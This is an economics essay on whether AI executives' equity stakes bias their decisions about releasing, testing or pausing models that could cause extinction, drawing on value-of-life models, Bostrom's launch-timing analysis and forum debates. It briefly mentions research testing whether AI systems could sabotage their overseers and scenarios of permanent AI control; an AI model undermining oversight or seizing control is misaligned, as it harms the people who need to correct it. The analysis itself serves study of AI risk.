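# Whether personal wealth can bias choices about risks that would ruin its holder

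## The dispute and the ideas it uses

A handful of firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build the most capable AI systems. Their chief executives own, or may come to own, very large stakes in them. Several of these executives have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic for humanity, and some put the chance at one in ten or higher. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the puzzle this way: "If everyone dies, they die too." The dispute is whether the wealth these executives gain from building AI affects their choices about a technology that, by their own account, might kill them.

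The question reached the general public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing's head of safety could avoid that risk by not flying, while the head of an AI company could not escape the catastrophe, and the dispute is about how much that difference matters.

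### How a company's value becomes an executive's wealth

Equity means shares, options and any other claim whose value rises with the value of the company. A share is part ownership of the company, and a shareholder's holding is worth the number of shares times the price. An option is a right to buy a share at an agreed price, and it is worth the difference between that price and the market price. Buyers pay for what they expect the company to earn, so news of a stronger model can make a shareholder richer the same day, years before the profits arrive, and news of a long delay can make the shareholder poorer.

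Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reported that each of the seven co-founders, including the chief executive Dario Amodei, holds between 237 and 241 million shares. At the offer price, each holding is worth about $20 billion, the figure that CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* also gives. The shares closed their first day at around $97 and fell to $85 by the next afternoon, so each founder lost nearly $3 billion on paper in less than a day. In late October, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, had valued much the same holdings at $14 billion each, based on a lower share price. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for some $280 million, but that is under 2 percent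 of the stake, and the rest of the fortune still rises and falls with the company.

The staff are in the same position on a smaller scale. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, found in the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91. At $83 a share, each option is worth about $80. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average employee's wealth after the IPO at over $40 million. An Anthropic executive who asks colleagues whether a model is safe is therefore mostly asking people whose own fortunes depend on the company.

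The founders' charitable pledges and Anthropic's governance both complicate the question of whether wealth biases the founders' choices. All seven have pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledge is voluntary and not legally binding. If they keep it, each still has about $4 billion at these prices, and a donor who cares about a cause may want the share price high for the cause's sake. Anthropic has also partly separated money from control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling stock to the public, describes a structure under which it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the directors. The founders have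 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, through a special share that pays them nothing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. Both groups own stock, which weakens the separation between money and control.

### The decisions at issue

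Equity matters to the dispute only through decisions that affect both the share price and the risk. The four most important are when to release a new model, how long to test it beforehand, how much money and talent to devote to safety, and whether to pause development altogether. The careful choice usually means giving up something shareholders will soon notice, such as a quarter's revenue or a lead over a rival. Its benefit is that a disaster does not happen, which does not appear in the company's accounts.

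*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on LessWrong (a web forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place), applies this to the people who evaluate risk at AI companies. Nearly all staff at these companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. An evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe therefore stands to lose a lot of money. The post proposes paying evaluators in cash instead. One commenter objected that when evaluators own shares and call for a halt anyway, colleagues can see what the warning cost them and will take it more seriously. This is a fair point about the warnings evaluators give, but it doesn't address those they talk themselves out of giving, and the commenter also ended up favoring cash.

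The pause is now a real proposal. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling on companies and governments to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

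### Ruin, survivable harm and expected value

The argument involves two kinds of bad outcome, and an executive's shares matter in quite different ways for each. Ruin is an outcome that kills the holder of the wealth or makes the wealth worthless to them. Here that mostly means human extinction, though permanent control by AI systems would also count if nobody then honoured share ownership. Survivable harm is serious damage to other people that leaves the executive alive and possibly still rich.

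Anthropic disclosed both kinds of risk to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its warnings about cyberattacks and misuse in biology. The company added that a catastrophic incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. People who talk about "doom" often don't distinguish between the two kinds. Amodei's well-known range of 10 to 25 percent, as quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, was for something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which a person might survive.

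Economists compare risky choices by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a founder has shares worth $20 billion and a new model ready. Releasing it now will add $2 billion to the stake if all goes well. Testing it for six more months will add only $1 billion, because a rival will win some customers. But the testing will catch a flaw that otherwise has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident.

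If the accident is survivable and knocks $5 billion off the stake, releasing now has an expected value of

0.99 × $2 billion − 0.01 × $5 billion = $1.93 billion,

against $1 billion for waiting. A founder who looks only at the shares releases now. Whatever the accident does to other people appears nowhere in the sum.

If the accident is ruin, the founder loses the whole $20 billion, and the sum becomes

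0.99 × $2 billion − 0.01 × $20 billion = $1.78 billion.

That is still better than waiting, which looks absurd because the calculation includes the loss of the founder's shares but not of the founder's life. If the life is counted as a loss too, the two choices are equally good when the founder values it at $78 billion, on top of the shares. Anyone who values their life more highly than that should wait. A person who already has $20 billion may well value it more highly, since another billion can add so little to their life, and the formal case for caution is based on this.

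### Three questions inside one

The question of whether money makes executives reckless has several parts. In the example, money could have an effect at three different points, and evidence about one may not be evidence about the others.

Getting rich could change what executives want, including how they weigh more wealth against staying alive, which is the tradeoff behind the $78 billion. People will run a given risk for a smaller gain if getting rich makes them want money more, but will demand a bigger gain if it makes them more attached to a pleasant life.

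Wealth could instead change what its holders believe. Suppose the founder wants the same things as before but comes to think the chance of the accident is 0.1 percent, when a neutral judge would say 1 percent. His point of indifference rises from $78 billion to $978 billion. He may love his life as much as anyone and still release the model, because he thinks the risk is low.

It could also work through what executives expect their rivals to do. Suppose a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous system whatever the founder does. The founder then faces the 1 percent risk whether he waits or not, so the value of his life doesn't affect the comparison, and waiting only costs him money. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years before founding an AI company, said in 2025 that he had come to see that "it's happening whether I do it or not". An expectation about rivals is also a belief,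 and money might bias it like any other. It deserves separate treatment because it can be accurate and still lead every company to do what none of them would do alone.

### The shared-downside argument and the replies to it

The shared-downside argument holds that executives need no further incentive to avoid extinction, since they would die in it too. A commenter made this argument at length under the LessWrong post *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models*. He imagined a king who orders a new vaccine for all his subjects and takes the same injection himself. If the king has got the chemistry wrong, he dies with everyone else, and the commenter argued that no law or public debate could hold him to account as firmly. He wrote that AI developers know that "all their wealth would mean nothing if AI kills everyone".

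There are three main replies. First, people could survive many of the harms AI might cause, so fear of their own death wouldn't stop them from risking those harms. Second, fear of death restrains only people who believe they are in danger, and the prospect of a fortune may make it easier not to believe this. Third, an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway can conclude that holding back would give up the fortune without making anyone safer.

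The king's defender came close to granting the second of these. When pressed on why so many people would work on something that might kill them, he answered that most of them must believe things will turn out fine, and that whether they are right to believe it "is another question". He had offered his argument as a reason to trust executives to avoid extinction, but this answer makes it only a reason to think that they do not expect it. His opponent imagined a different king, whose vaccine kills only after ten years and who is offered a lucrative deal by the neighbouring country that supplies it. That king could talk himself into accepting the vaccine without wishing to die.

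### Money among other motives

Even if an executive makes a reckless choice, equity may not be the cause, because people build AI for other reasons too. The critic in the LessWrong debate agreed that "it is not money alone", and mentioned prestige, access to senior people in government and the chance to build what nobody has built before. David Krueger, giving evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee, named "the desire to make tons of money" (transcript on openparliament.ca), but also the belief that somebody else will do it anyway and, for some people, a wish to usher in a new species. Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", which is closer to curiosity than to greed. *Making Sense of the Death Race* accepts that there is a little truth in the get-rich-before-we-die explanation, but gives more weight to optimism and to a professional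 culture that has grown used to appalling odds.

Some of the history also counts against money as the explanation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, shows that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. He also names researchers who risked losing equity by leaving AI companies, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million when he quit OpenAI in 2024. This is strong evidence against the theory Alexander is disputing, that the companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. It is much weaker evidence on whether personal wealth biases choices about the danger. Amodei's fears in 2013 cannot have come from a stake he did not have, but his later stake may have affected how large he thinks the danger is, or how much delay he thinks it justifies. The researchers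 who resigned are the people whom equity influenced least. Finding out how it affects the others would require comparing people who held similar views but different stakes, or following the same person's judgements as the stake grew.

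## Why greater wealth should make a person more careful about death

The exchange about the king and his vaccine took place in the comments on *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models*, an October 2024 post in which researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere introduced tests of whether an AI system could undermine the people overseeing it. A critic complained that the heads of AI companies faced no fines or criminal penalties for endangering everyone, and said they should at least debate the scientists who think them reckless. The commenter who defended them replied that a chief executive could take part in a debate and then go back to what he was doing before. If chief executives build unsafe AI, he wrote, "they and everyone they valued in this life die", which he called "a really good incentive" not to build it.

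The critic replied that people often help to do harm without feeling responsible for it, as when voters elect a corrupt president. The commenter answered that such voters usually expect to keep what they have and can live happily under that president, whereas someone who expects AI to kill everyone expects to lose everything. He added that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both have families, and that their two companies then employed almost 2,000 people, who surely did not all want to die. He allowed for some wishful thinking but doubted that so many people could talk themselves out of, say, 40 percent of their worry. The critic thought that glory and power would be enough to make them do it.

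The argument so far applies to anyone who would rather live, rich or poor. Economics makes it much stronger by adding that the richer people are, the less they should be willing to risk their lives for more money. If that is right, an executive's fortune is a reason to trust him with decisions that risk extinction, because a poorer person in the same job would have more to gain and less to lose.

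### The value of a year of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He measures how good a person's situation is with a number called utility, and he gives death a utility of zero. The zero is only a convention, but it means that being alive must have a utility above zero, or nobody would mind dying.

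The central quantity in his model is the value of a year of life,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here c is consumption, the amount a person spends on living in a year, and u(c) is the utility of a year lived at that level. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the utility that one more dollar adds. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the utility of a year into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses those dollars as a multiple of the person's annual spending.

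For an average American, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Economists often estimate the value of life by comparing the wages of dangerous and safe jobs. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for each expected death. Jones uses roughly that figure for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000, compared with average annual consumption of $40,000.

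In the model, people choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and brings a fixed chance that everyone dies. They should stop when

v(c) = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate and δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and they should stop once a year of life has risen in value from 6 years of consumption to 10.

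How soon this happens depends on curvature, or gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When gamma is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting about a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. When gamma is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent rather than 1 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should never switch the AI on. Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent for illustration, so the results are mainly useful for showing how much the answer depends on gamma.

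The same rule implies different choices for people with different incomes, because v(c) rises with consumption whenever gamma is 1 or more. Jones concluded that people in poor countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, while rich people would be "much less willing to take such gambles". He explained in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that an extra thousand dollars is worth a lot to a poor person and less to a rich one.

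### How much risk a doubling is worth

The accepted risk is the highest probability of death a person would take in return for a given gain. Suppose someone can stay as they are, with utility u(before), or take a gamble that kills them with probability p and otherwise leaves them with u(after). Since death counts as zero, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × u(after). The person is indifferent when

(1 − p) × u(after) = u(before),

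and therefore

p = 1 − u(before) / u(after).

Jones uses the same formula to find the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking, but replaces one person's utility with the welfare of the whole population.

Two people face the same gamble, in which their consumption doubles for good if they survive. One is an average American who consumes $40,000 a year, and the other is an executive who consumes $40 million. If c is annual consumption divided by $40,000, then c is 1 for the average American and 1,000 for the executive. Utility is 6 + ln c when gamma is 1 and 7 − 1/c when gamma is 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. The constants 6 and 7 make a year of life worth 6 years of consumption to the average person in both cases.

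| Gamma | Person | Utility before | Utility after | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 6 + ln 1 = 6 | 6 + ln 2 = 6.693 | 1 − 6/6.693 = 10.4% |
| 1 | Executive | 6 + ln 1,000 = 12.908 | 6 + ln 2,000 = 13.601 | 1 − 12.908/13.601 = 5.1% |
| 2 | Average | 7 − 1/1 = 6 | 7 − 1/2 = 6.5 | 1 − 6/6.5 = 7.7% |
| 2 | Executive | 7 − 1/1,000 = 6.999 | 7 − 1/2,000 = 6.9995 | 1 − 6.999/6.9995 = 0.007% |

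In the logarithmic case, the doubling adds 0.693 to both people's utility, but the executive has about twice as much to lose, so he accepts about half the risk. When gamma is 2, he accepts a risk of about 1 in 14,000, roughly a thousandth of what the average person would take. Utility then cannot exceed 7 at any level of consumption, and the executive's is already 6.999. He would accept a risk of only 0.014 percent even for infinite consumption, leaving aside any extra years of life that AI might bring.

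The formula also leaves out the other people the commenter mentioned, because setting ruin at zero counts only the executive's own life. If the deaths of his family and friends together matter as much to him as his own, ruin has a utility of −12.908 in the logarithmic case, and the risk he accepts for a doubling becomes 0.693 / (13.601 + 12.908), or 2.6 percent.

An executive with a gamma of 1 is more careful than the average person, but he would still accept a 1-in-20 chance that he and everyone else would die in order to go from $40 million a year to $80 million. Even if he grieves for his family, he would accept a chance of about 1 in 40. Only an executive with the higher gamma is someone the public might want in charge of a dangerous technology.

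When gamma is 2, the executive is so careful mostly because he has almost no use for more money. An extra dollar adds one-millionth as much utility for him as for the average person, while his life is only about a sixth better (6.999 against 6). If the assumption that he has so little use for more money is wrong, most of his caution disappears.

### Does the value of life rise fast enough?

For a small percentage gain in consumption, the risk of death a person will accept is roughly the gain divided by v(c). An average person, whose v(c) is about 6, would accept a risk of about one sixth of 1 percent for a 1 percent raise. The executive will be more careful about the same percentage raise only if his v(c) is above 6, which requires the dollar value of his life to have risen faster than his consumption. The income elasticity of the value of life is the percentage by which that value rises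 when income rises by 1 percent, so the argument holds only if this elasticity is above 1.

Most estimates are lower than that. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reported elasticities of 0.5 to 0.6 from labor and product markets. Estimates from more recent wage data are between 0.5 and 0.7 for the United States and about 1 for other countries. Estimates based on how the premium for dangerous work changed as workers' incomes rose over time are higher, at 1.5 to 1.7. At an elasticity of 0.55, doubling a person's income raises the dollar value they put on their life by less than half, so they become more willing to risk death for a given percentage raise. This is the opposite of what Jones concluded.

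Kaplow showed that this conflicts with the usual assumptions about gamma. A high gamma implies an elasticity at least as high, and even a gamma below 1 is hard to reconcile with the estimates. In Jones's model, the elasticity is gamma + 1/v(c). For the average person, v(c) is 6, so the elasticity is 1.17 when gamma is 1 and 2.17 when gamma is 2. Both are well above most estimates from wage data. An elasticity of 0.5 would need a gamma of about one third.

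Putting that gamma into the example reverses the result. Utility becomes 4.5 + 1.5 × c^(2/3), which again makes a year of life worth 6 to the average person. The doubling takes the average person from 6 to 6.88 and the executive from 154.5 to 242.6. The average person now accepts a risk of

1 − 6/6.88 = 12.8 percent,

and the executive accepts

1 − 154.5/242.6 = 36.3 percent.

The two people are equally careful when gamma is five sixths, and the executive is more reckless at any lower value.

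I would be wrong to treat 36 percent as a forecast of anyone's behavior.

The wage data describe workers on ordinary pay who face small extra risks, and include nobody who spends $40 million a year. If the elasticity stayed at 0.55 up to that level of spending, a year of the executive's life would be worth about a quarter of what he spends in a year. Jones, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, points out that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since people would surely give up that much to be alive to consume anything. The elasticity must therefore rise somewhere between the factory worker and the billionaire, but the data do not show where, or whether it rises enough to make the billionaire more careful than the worker.

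Much of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from thinking about fixed sums. If both people are offered an extra $40,000 a year and gamma is 1, the average person accepts a 10.4 percent risk, as before, and the executive accepts 0.008 percent. Even with a gamma of one third, he accepts only 0.065 percent. Someone with his money would accept almost no risk of death for a modest bonus, whatever the right value of gamma. But gains from equity grow in proportion to the holding. A new model that raises the share price by 10 percent adds $2,000 to a $20,000 holding and $2 billion to a $20 billion one.

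### What gamma is likely to be

Evidence from financial markets supports the argument much more strongly. Economists infer gamma from the extra return that people demand for holding risky investments, and Kaplow reports that recent such estimates were above 1, often well above it. Macroeconomists also mostly work with values of 1 or more. Another reason Jones prefers a gamma above 1 is that, at 1 or below, his model recommends accepting any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. That is a reasonable ground for choosing a rule for society, but it is weak evidence about what a particular executive wants, since people can have unappealing preferences.

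The investment and wage data may disagree because the model uses gamma to describe both how people feel about losing money and how the value of staying alive changes as they get richer. Someone might hate losing a tenth of their savings and still take a dangerous job for modestly higher pay. Estimates of that person's gamma would then be high from investment data and low from wage data, and it isn't obvious which should guide a prediction about a gamble between a fortune and death. The wage data at least involve death, which seems a good reason not to set them aside.

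Gamma also differs between people, and it may be lower among those who run AI companies. Jones said in the SIEPR article that if the entrepreneurs designing AI are very tolerant of risk, "they may be more willing to take these gambles" than the average person. A fairly small difference in gamma would cancel the effect of wealth. An executive with a gamma of 0.9 would accept an 8.2 percent risk of death for a doubling, slightly more than the 7.7 percent that an average person with a gamma of 2 would accept. Founding a company means giving up a safe salary for a small chance of a very large gain, so founders are probably less cautious about money than most people.

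### Wealth that buys more than consumption

The example treats the executive's money as something he spends. A founder of Anthropic with a $20 billion stake could spend $40 million a year and use up only 0.2 percent of it annually. He could double his spending without any rise in the company's shares. As far as consumption goes, another billion is worth nothing to him, and he should accept no risk of death to get it. The shared-downside argument is most persuasive in this case, but the case also suggests that consumption is the wrong measure, because people with far more than they can spend often keep trying to get richer.

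They might be getting control over events, a higher rank among other people, or the power to give. Any of these can go into the formula. If a gain makes a person's life better by a fraction x, the accepted risk of death is x / (1 + x). Suppose the executive with a gamma of 2 thinks the influence he would gain by doubling his fortune would make his life 5 percent better. He would then accept a 4.8 percent risk of death, nearly 700 times the 0.007 percent he accepts for the extra consumption. The 5 percent is invented, but even 1 percent would raise the accepted risk to about 1 percent, so a slight taste for influence would make the accepted risk much larger than the table shows.

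A person's rank in wealth could matter more if AI succeeds. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes and responds to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, which argues that advanced AI could permanently freeze the distribution of wealth. AI would do all the work, including starting companies, so nobody could rise through their own work. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so everyone would earn the same rate of return. Total wealth might grow enormously, but each person's share would stay the same.

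This would give someone who is already rich a reason to hurry. In the SIEPR article, Jones says that with growth of 10 percent a year "We're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates", and extra consumption would then hardly be worth competing for. Relative position would still be scarce, and the few years before the change would be the last chance to improve it. The argument assumes that governments keep protecting property and don't redistribute it, which seems a lot to assume about so large an upheaval. A person near the top of the rankings also has little room to rise.

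A donor's reasons for wanting money are also reasons for fearing extinction. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, each will have about $16 billion to donate. A second $16 billion might do nearly as much good as the first, since the world's problems are far larger than either sum. Money for giving therefore loses its value much more slowly than money for spending, which on its own would justify accepting more risk. But the same catastrophe would kill the people the donor hopes to help. A donor who counts the benefit to them must also count their deaths, which gives ruin a value far below zero and lowers the acceptable risk again.

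The argument is harder to apply to control, because each additional unit of control can be worth more than the last. Going from 49 to 51 percent of the votes in a company changes far more than going from 20 to 22. Someone who expects the leading AI company to shape the future of the world may also care about being first for reasons that have little to do with what money can buy. Wage data can't be used to estimate how much, because employers don't compensate workers for danger with influence over humanity's future. At Anthropic, a higher share price does not give the founders more votes, but it makes it easier to raise money for computers and staff, which increases what the company they control can do.

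## Why shared loss still leaves a gap between the holder and everyone else

The calculations so far concern how much risk an executive would take with his own life. Extinction would also kill everyone else, and a risk that is acceptable to him may not be acceptable to them, even if he is rational, judges the odds correctly and would die too. An externality is a harm that a decision causes to people other than the decider. When one person risks extinction for private gain, nearly all of the harm is an externality, because his own loss is limited to his life and the lives of the few people he loves, out of about 8.2 billion.

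Jones's model has no such gap. His condition for running the AI a little longer does include the population, N, but on both sides:

δ × N × v(c) ≤ g × N.

A risk is acceptable for a population of N people if the chance of extinction, δ, times the value of all the lives lost, N × v(c), is no more than the extra growth, g, times the number of people who enjoy it. When everyone gets the growth and everyone runs the risk, N cancels, so the answer for eight billion people is the same as for one. If a single shareholder got all the growth, the right side would shrink to g, and the highest acceptable risk would be N times smaller. But a shareholder who counts only his own life would still use the condition for one person, δ × v(c) ≤ g.

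### Small steps

Take the executive with a gamma of 2 who consumes $40 million a year, 1,000 times the American average. Suppose that releasing a new model would raise his consumption by 10 percent for good. His utility would go from 7 − 1/1,000 = 6.999 to 7 − 1/1,100 = 6.999091, so he would accept a risk of

1 − 6.999/6.999091 = 0.0013 percent,

or 13 in a million. To him this is a very small risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, which means that they run about this much risk every week.

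But 13 in a million across 8.2 billion people is about 107,000 expected deaths. In return the executive gets $4 million a year, or less than $40 a year for each expected death. Even if he cared about ten others as much as himself, he would still accept about one eleventh of the risk, or nearly 10,000 expected deaths.

Fear of death is much better at preventing large gambles than small ones. This executive would refuse a 1 percent risk for any amount of money, since he would accept at most a 0.014 percent risk even for infinite consumption. The public would presumably want him to refuse it too. His interests and theirs differ over risks too small to frighten one person. With a gamma of 1, they differ over much larger risks as well, because the same 10 percent rise would persuade him to accept a risk of 0.73 percent, or 60 million expected deaths.

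Small risks can also add up. If the executive kept every gain, he would want each new one less, and his total risk would stay below 0.014 percent. But if rivals caught up after each release and wiped out his gain, he would be willing to take the same risk again. A thousand such releases would carry a total risk of about 1.3 percent, which he would never have accepted all at once.

These figures assume that nobody else benefits from the release, which is too harsh. With a gamma of 2, an average American would accept a risk of 13 in a million for about $3 a year. Many users would get more than that from a better model, so they might want it released as much as the executive does. But with a gamma of 1, each would need about $1,800 a year to accept the 0.73 percent risk.

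The public's gain from hurrying is the benefit of having the model now instead of later. In the earlier example, a founder who spent six more months on testing gave up $1 billion because a rival won some of the customers, but those customers still had a model to use. Much of the founder's gain from hurrying therefore comes at the expense of the rival's shareholders, while everyone shares the added danger.

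In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate that a planner acting for all of humanity, with a realistic aversion to risk, would pay a great deal to prevent extinction. The planner might not build the most powerful AI at all if some risk remained. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. An externality would lead to this kind of underspending, because a company that delays a model for safety pays for the delay but gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

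### A career against a 1 percent risk

The gap can exist even when the holder is not a billionaire. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, argues that people who care about humanity's survival could still have good personal reasons to endanger it. They would have such reasons if the action benefits them, the extinction it might cause is uncertain or distant, and they don't value humanity's survival enormously more than their other interests.

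In one of Grace's examples, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that the AI has bad motives and that giving resources to such systems slowly takes power away from humanity. But one client's fee makes hardly any difference, and avoiding that small harm would cost the client $9,900.

Her other example is closer to the decisions of AI companies. Someone must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off, which would badly damage their career. They think that models will become deadly at some size, and that there is a 1 percent chance that this one is large enough. They value the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. Deploying the model therefore carries an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career. If calling off the project would destroy half the career's value, the person should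 go ahead, and would have to value humanity's future at more than fifty careers to stop.

It may seem odd to put so low a value on a future that includes one's own life. The executive with a gamma of 2 would not accept the risk for money alone, so the career would have to offer him something more, such as influence or achievement. The example is much more plausible for employees who are not yet rich. An average earner with the same gamma would accept a 1 percent risk of death for a lasting raise of about 6.5 percent, and a successful career at a leading AI company would raise their pay by far more than that.

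The gap is wider when the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it, as Grace notes it does in many scenarios. The shared-downside argument depends on the executive being alive to suffer the consequences. A 60-year-old chief executive whose choices lead to extinction in forty years will probably have died by then. He may care about his children, but his own survival gives him little reason for caution. Grace adds that people have even less reason to hold back if they expect others to deploy the system anyway.

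### More years instead of more money

More money adds little to the rich executive's life, but extra years could add a great deal, and advanced AI might provide them by curing diseases and slowing ageing. Jones found that this possibility makes people willing to accept far more risk. With a gamma of 2 and growth of 10 percent a year, the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking is 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, that limit rises to 29 percent.

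To get these figures, Jones adds up utility over future years and gives less weight to later ones, partly because people may have died by then and partly because he discounts the future by 1 percent a year. Ordinary growth without AI gives a total of 325. Faster growth raises it to only 341.7, because utility cannot exceed 7. Halving the death rate as well raises it to 458, because people have more years in which to enjoy a utility close to 7. The acceptable risks follow from the same formula as before:

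1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent, and 1 − 325/458 = 29 percent.

Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units" because both change the chance of being alive.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Risk the average person accepts | Risk the executive accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 4.9% | 0.005% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 29% | 25% |

The prospect of longer life makes the executive almost as willing to gamble as the average person. He has little use for more money, but that gives him no reason to turn down another century of a very pleasant life.

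The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who for two decades was among the best-known writers on the danger of human extinction, takes this reasoning much further. Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

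(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97 percent is better than never launching. If AI adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The 97 percent depends on people valuing a year in the distant future as highly as next year. If they discount future years by 3 percent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, his formula gives a limit of about 44 percent. Waiting may also be better than launching now if the technology is becoming safer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give an optimal delay of eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with it. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the delays are 9.4 and 11.3 years.

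Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, leaves future generations for later work, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He advises developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before using it fully. When he posted the paper on a forum, he asked readers not to fixate on the numbers.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom was not satisfied by these caveats. He argues that most people, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. Many also care about future generations, whom the calculation omits. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

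A critic in the forum discussion thought that Bostrom had assumed his answer. If only the present generation counts, and only AI can greatly extend its life, then naturally it should gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that governments in practice do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. I think the critic is right, since hardly anyone would think it a minor matter if humanity ended after the present generation had lived happy lives.

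Another commenter, taking up a point by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, said that a calculation that leaves out people's wish for their children and humanity to survive would suit only selfish people. That is a serious weakness in a guide to policy, but it matters less when predicting what a self-interested executive might do, because such a person could make this calculation.

### Why one person would launch sooner than humanity should

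A model published by Damon Binder in 2021, which Bostrom cites, shows how far apart the two can be. In each year before superintelligence, there is some background chance of disaster from other causes. Launching superintelligence ends that danger if it works and is fatal if it fails, but the risk of failure falls as research continues. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research removes more danger than the year itself brings. If b is the yearly background risk and k is the rate at which the launch risk falls, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

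b / (b + k).

Suppose that research reduces the launch risk by 10 percent a year and that humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. Humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to 0.1/10.1, or about 1 percent. A person who cares only about his own survival has a much higher background risk, because he will die eventually even if humanity does not. If his chance of dying is 1 percent a year, and a successful launch would save him, he should launch when the risk falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent. That is about 22 years before the best time for humanity.

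A chief executive who sold his entire stake in the company would still have the same number of years left to live and the same hope of gaining more. A government official who took over the decision, or one of Anthropic's financially disinterested trustees, would have that hope too. Rules about equity could remove a reason to hurry for the sake of the share price, but not the reason that comes from hoping to live longer.

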